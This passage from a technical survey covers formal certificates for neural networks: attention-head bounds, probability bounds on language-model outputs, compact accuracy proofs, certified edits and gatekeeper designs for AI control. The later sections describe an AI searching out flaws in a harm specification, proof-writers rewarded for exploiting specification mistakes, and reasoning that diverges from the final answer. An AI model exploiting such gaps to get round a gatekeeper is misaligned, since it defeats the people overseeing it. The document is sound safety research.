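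Ataei's certificate treats these products as separate unknowns in a matrix, like the semidefinite relaxations described earlier. Unlike the other methods for attention, it guarantees that halving the allowed change to the tokens cuts the limit on its error to about a quarter. The output's range of movement only halves, so the bound becomes almost exact for small changes. On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, it was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Each certificate covers one head on its own and one direction of its output, so it doesn't bound the whole model's output.

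Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask whether a head keeps giving the most attention to the same token when the embeddings change slightly. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it is enough to show that every rival's score stays below the leader's. In the first layer of some transformers, the difference between two scores is a quadratic function of the changes. If each change α_k lies in [−1, 1] and the difference is

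c + (sum of a_k·α_k) + (sum of H_kl·α_k·α_l)

then it is at most c, plus the absolute values of all the a_k and of every H_kl with k ≠ l, plus the positive H_kk. If this total is negative, the rival can't overtake. A checker can add it up in one pass. GPT-2 rescales its embeddings before computing the scores, which adds one more error term to the total.

They applied this to two heads in GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had both identified as detecting a repeated name. When each embedding number could change by up to 0.0005, the method certified one head on all 60 test sentences and the other on only one. The heads may therefore differ in a way that a single run doesn't show, although a failed certificate doesn't prove that the second head's attention shifts. The certified changes are also too small to turn one sentence into another. Zhang and colleagues estimate that even changes of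 0.001 to 0.002 cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token.

For deeper layers and for the model's output, they replace the earlier layers with a linear approximation and need a limit on its error. They have a proven limit, but on a small test transformer it was at least 75 times larger than the error they estimated from samples, so they use the sampled estimate, multiplied by 1.5 or 2 for safety. They call the results sound, and attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests. But the largest error in a sample can be smaller than the true maximum, so by the standard of the earlier sections these results are strong evidence rather than certificates.

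Lipschitz bounds do no better at this size. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports that a 145-million-parameter transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, while an ordinary model reached 39.4%. Matching that accuracy raised the bound to 10^264, which would make any certified radius uselessly small.

### Bounds on what a language model writes

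Certificates can reach much larger models if they cover only one prompt. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and software draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that the response to a given prompt passes some test.

Suppose a model gives a complete, acceptable response to a prompt with probability 0.6 and a complete, forbidden one with probability 0.1, and otherwise starts its response with "Sure". The probability of an acceptable response is then between 0.6 and 0.9. To narrow this range, BEAVER runs the model once more to find what can follow "Sure". It always extends the most probable unfinished response, and its bounds are valid whenever it stops. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^160 sequences of 32 tokens, but most are so improbable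 that they barely affect the bounds.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. They called a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable response was below 0.9. Of 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, they proved 279 risky and one safe for Llama-3.3-70B, and left 20 undecided. Sampling whole responses, with the same maximum number of model runs, settled only 34. Each prompt took about two minutes on average.

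The number of parameters matters little for BEAVER because it only runs the model and doesn't have to bound the model's outputs over a region of inputs. But the result covers one prompt, responses of at most 32 tokens, and one way of sampling tokens. Adding even one word to the prompt requires a new calculation. Wadhwa and colleagues can extend the result to a collection of prompts only statistically, by testing a random sample.

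The record of explored responses is less than about 5 MB, so it could serve as a certificate. A checker would have to confirm the probabilities by running the model on the same unfinished responses, about 500 times per prompt for Llama-3.3-70B on the toxicity test. Checking would take almost as much computation as running BEAVER, because BEAVER already uses the fewest runs that any such search needs for a given tolerance. The trusted base would also have to include the 70-billion-parameter model's floating-point arithmetic.

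The test itself is a second limitation. For toxicity, the test is another neural network, and a response fails if that network gives it a score of 0.5 or higher. The bounds apply only to those scores, which a person might disagree with.

### Compact proofs of average accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove a lower bound on a model's average accuracy over all its inputs, rather than proving that no input breaks a property. They can therefore leave some inputs unanalyzed and count them as wrong.

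Gross and colleagues studied Max-of-K, a task in which the model reads K numbers and outputs the largest. In the main experiment K was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, which gives 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The model was a transformer with one layer, one attention head and about 8,000 parameters. They trained 151 copies from different random seeds, which averaged 99.92% accuracy.

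Each proof combines a program C, which reads a model's weights and returns a number, with a mathematical argument that, for every model of this design, the number is no higher than the model's true accuracy. Running C on a particular model completes the proof, and the proof's length is roughly the amount of computation C needs. The same program works for all 151 models because the argument holds for any weights.

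C can run the model on every input. To shorten the computation, Gross and colleagues used mechanistic interpretability, working out from a network's weights what algorithm it carries out. They devised 102 proof strategies: the exhaustive check, one whose computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, and 100 variants that need less computation.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy (average) |
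|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than the exhaustive one and loses less than five percentage points. Reducing computation by another factor of 16 loses another 25 points.

A bound on average accuracy is a much weaker claim than a property that holds for every input. Even a bound of 99.9% would allow more than 16,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, and it wouldn't limit how bad they were. Such a bound may be acceptable for ordinary mistakes, but not for a failure that must never happen.

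### How an explanation shortens a proof

The trained models all use the same method. The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.44. For the input 40, 41, 40, 40, the head therefore gives 41 a weight of 3.44/(3.44 + 3), or about 53%, and the model outputs 41 by a narrow margin. The margin is wider when the gap between the largest number and the others is larger.

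The cubic proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Fix the largest number and the last number, and let the other two positions hold a and b. For any wrong answer, take the amount by which its score exceeds the right answer's, and multiply by the total that softmax divides by. If we ignore the order of the numbers, each position contributes a separate term, so the result has the form

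base + g(a) + g(b)

This is the average of base + 2·g(a) and base + 2·g(b). If the model is right when both positions hold a and when both hold b, both of these values are negative. Their average is then negative too, so the model is also right when one position holds a and the other holds b. The proof only has to consider inputs with at most three different numbers, and it assumes the worst-case order for them.

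The sub-cubic proofs check pairs of numbers instead of triples. They treat all numbers well below the maximum together and assume the worst copying behaviour among them. This can make the bound too low when two parts of the model depend on the same number. For example, let f = −10·y and g = 10·y + z, where y and z are each 0 or 1. The true minimum of f + g is 0, but minimising f and g separately gives −10 + 0 = −10, because the first calculation uses y = 1 and the second uses y = 0.

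A refinement that Gross and colleagues call the "mean+diff trick" moves the average of g over z, which is 10·y + 0.5, into the first part. The first part is then 0.5 for both values of y and the second is z − 0.5, so their separate minima add up to exactly 0. In the models, the trick raised the sub-cubic bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

A wrong explanation weakens the bound but can't produce a false proof, because the argument for C holds for every set of weights. The explanation therefore has the same role as the slopes in α-CROWN. Better explanations also gave stronger bounds. Part of the sub-cubic proof replaces a table of attention scores with a simple pattern, and the bounds were higher for models whose scores fitted the pattern more closely.

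Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, see this as a promising way to judge explanations of networks. They cite two groups that published incompatible but apparently valid explanations of the same model. Proofs let researchers compare such explanations, since the better one should allow a higher bound for the same amount of computation. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), Wu and colleagues found this when they used a more detailed explanation of networks that had learned a kind of abstract algebra.

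### Errors without structure

No explanation accounts for every weight. The unexplained part may look like noise, but the proof has to allow for the worst effect it could have. If 10,000 independent errors are each +1 or −1, their sum is usually around 100 in size. A proof that uses only the size of each error has to allow for a sum of 10,000. If the same thing happens in the next layer, the two overestimates multiply.

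Gross and colleagues had this problem even with a one-layer model. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices, and replacing the table with a simple pattern leaves only a small error. But when they simplified each matrix separately to save computation, the worst combination of the small errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. They call such errors structureless and suspect that often no short explanation exists for why these errors don't build up in practice.

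The accumulation of errors across layers looks like the main obstacle to compact proofs for large models, which have many layers. Gross and colleagues suggest giving up worst-case bounds and estimating how errors typically combine. That might scale much better, but the result would no longer be a proof, and it could be badly wrong if training had produced errors that reinforce each other.

The 2026 paper on crosscoders tries to remove a different bottleneck, the need to write a new proof by hand for every model and task. A crosscoder is a tool that describes a network's activity in many layers at once as a sum of shared features. The paper shows how to turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model. If the description was off by at most e in the previous layer, its error in the next layer is at most

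K·e + (the new error in this layer)

where K is a Lipschitz bound for the layer. This recursion shows why depth is a problem. With K = 3 and a new error of 0.1 per layer, the limit after ten layers is about 2,950.

The resulting bounds are useful for single layers but meaningless for a whole model. Part of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron. In a model with 33 million parameters, a training penalty raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but made the description 20% less accurate. The error terms are still too large for a whole-model proof.

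### Certified edits

Developers sometimes change a trained model to remove a dangerous ability, then test whether the ability is gone. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) proves that such an edit removes one skill and preserves another for every input in a region. The skills are simple and rule-based, such as recognising that a text has more opening quotation marks than closing ones.

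They also prove that no fixed procedure with finitely many tests can establish removal if it looks only at the model's outputs. The proof hides the skill between the test points. Suppose someone tests a one-input model at every multiple of 0.1. Three ReLUs can form a narrow bump,

ReLU(x − 0.21) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.25) + ReLU(x − 0.29)

which rises to 0.04 at x = 0.25 and is zero outside the interval from 0.21 to 0.29. If we subtract 0.02, the output is negative at every test point but positive between 0.23 and 0.27, where the skill survives. Choosing the next test from earlier answers doesn't help, because someone can place the bump wherever the procedure never looks.

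Training can also produce such pockets by accident. Uddin and colleagues studied 160 small trained models with four or five inputs. In three of them, an edit passed tests on a full grid of inputs and on 1,000 random inputs, but an exact solver found an input where the skill remained. The regions where it remained probably filled less than about a millionth of the input space.

The table shows the extent of their positive results. A radius is how much each number in the input or embedding can change before the proof stops applying.

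| Model | Method | Removal radius | Preservation radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, 16 hidden units | Exact | at least 0.6 | 0.0996 |
| Simplified transformer, 8 numbers per token | Exact | 0.0156 | 0.0125 |
| Standard transformer, 2 layers, 64 numbers per token | Linear bounds | 0.0091 | 0.0079 |

For the simplified transformer, which uses threshold gates instead of softmax, the proof covers every sequence of six tokens and a small region around each. The edit made the preserved skill more fragile, reducing its radius from 0.0344 to 0.0125. The exact method runs out of time on models not much larger than this. In a version with one head, widening the tokens from 8 numbers to 12 pushed it past the five-minute limit.

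For the standard transformer, CROWN replaces the exact solver. Swapping one token moves the embedding about 324 times the certified radius, so these proofs cover noise in a text's embedding but not a change of wording. In both cases the evidence is the output of the solver or CROWN, so those programs remain in the trusted base. Even GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token.

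The effect on a preserved skill also depends on the type of edit. Switching off neurons that the skill doesn't use leaves it unharmed. Steering, another common method, adds a fixed list of numbers to the hidden values. In one small model, a high dose of steering lowered the preserved skill's radius from 0.0996 to 0.0656. In the simplified transformer, no tested dose of steering removed one skill and kept the other.

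A model can also keep using the information behind a skill after the skill is removed. In one small network, an edit provably kept the skill's output below its threshold, but the forbidden input could still change that output by up to 10, compared with 63 before the edit.

Uddin and colleagues say that more than scale separates these results from real dangers. A program can decide whether a text has more opening than closing quotation marks, but none can decide in general whether a text "exhibits a harmful skill", and people disagree about many cases.

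### Certifying actions instead of the network

Another approach is to check a network's actions instead of proving properties of the network itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a general form of this approach. It combines a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that, according to the model, the system meets the specification. In one version, a small gatekeeper program blocks every action that lacks a valid certificate. ARIA, a British government research agency, has funded work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme.

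An example from Komendantskaya shows how a gatekeeper could work. A neural network controls a car that follows another car moving at constant speed. If the rear car can brake at rate B and is closing the gap at speed v, it can avoid a collision as long as the gap is more than v²/(2B). Komendantskaya would use this formula to prove a property of the network. A gatekeeper could instead use it to check each command the network gives.

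Suppose B is 5 metres per second squared, v is 20 metres per second and the gap is 50 metres. Stopping the approach takes 400/10 = 40 metres. If the network proposes holding its speed for 0.4 seconds, the gatekeeper allows it because the gap would still be 42 metres. Holding it for a full second would shrink the gap to 30 metres, so the gatekeeper brakes instead. This check works regardless of how many parameters the network has, and even if the network is badly trained or malicious.

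The argument for using this approach with powerful AI systems has four premises:

1. People can define formally which outcomes count as harm.
2. A model of the world predicts well enough which actions lead to those outcomes.
3. Some program, possibly the AI system itself, can find certificates for enough useful actions. Nobody has to trust this program.
4. A simple checker blocks every action without a valid certificate, and the AI system has no other way to act.

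The definition of harm is the hardest premise to defend for a general-purpose system, for the reason Uddin and colleagues give. Wadhwa and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that every safety evaluation already relies on some decidable test, so an unreliable test undermines ordinary benchmarks as much as proofs. That is a fair comparison between proving and testing, but a gatekeeper has to withstand a system that searches for actions that pass, and such a search will tend to find the places where the definition is wrong. A better reply is to limit the system to tasks where harm is easy to define, such as driving without collisions, and accept that the guarantee covers only those tasks.

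The model of the world raises the same difficulty as the models in control. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that strong guarantees about the physical world are unattainable, because models only approximate it and nobody can measure its starting state completely. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for quantitative guarantees, which allow for uncertainty in the model, so that a certificate can limit the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. This answers part of the objection, but the limit is only as accurate as the probabilities in the model.

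How serious this is depends on the task. In the driving example, a more cautious model would allow for the front car braking, and the gatekeeper would require a larger gap. For a system that advises millions of people, the model would have to predict what they do with the advice, and no existing model is close to doing that.

The premise about finding certificates has much better support. Proof-carrying code worked this way in 1996. A gatekeeper also avoids some of the worst-case hardness described earlier, because the AI system can choose to propose actions that have short proofs. Someone who verifies a fixed network has no such choice. If the system can't find a proof for an action, the gatekeeper blocks the action, which makes the system less useful but not less safe. It is not known how often this would happen, and people would be tempted to switch off a gatekeeper that blocked nearly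 everything.

Existing verified checkers are evidence that the checker can be simple and reliable. They don't show that the AI system can act only through the gatekeeper, which depends on the security of the computers and on the people who operate them. The gatekeeper must also check actions in combination, because two messages that are harmless separately can be dangerous together.

The check must also apply to the system's action, not its account of that action. Wadhwa and colleagues looked at cases where a model's written reasoning contained code that passed a security check. In 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for another, they proved that the final answer had more than a 10% chance of failing the same check.

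### AI systems that write proofs

AI systems can now write proofs that a proof assistant accepts. A certificate's checker doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, so these systems could, for example, do much of the work that compact proofs now require from people. An AI system could examine a network, propose an explanation, write the program C and prove that C never overestimates the network's accuracy.

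The length of the shortest proof depends only on the network, the property and the rules that the checker accepts, so reducing the compute needed for search doesn't shorten it. In the earlier rounding example, the case-split tree is enormous no matter how skilled its author is. An AI system could use the short rounding argument instead, but only if the checker accepts such arguments. Proof assistants do, so they allow many more short proofs than a format designed for one verifier.

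Nobody knows how much certificates for trained networks can be improved. People devised the 102 strategies for Max-of-K, and an AI system might find another that proves 95% accuracy with as little computation as the sub-cubic proofs. But if the leftover errors in a large model have no structure, there may be no short proof. And unless NP equals coNP, some true properties have no short certificate in any format.

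Better provers also make it more important that the specification is correct. If developers reward an AI system for every proof that passes, training will favour proofs that exploit a mistake in the specification as much as proofs of what the developers meant. Suppose the specification for the following car measures the gap from a sensor on the roof instead of from the front bumper. The gatekeeper can then accept a correct proof that the gap stays above zero even though the cars can still collide.
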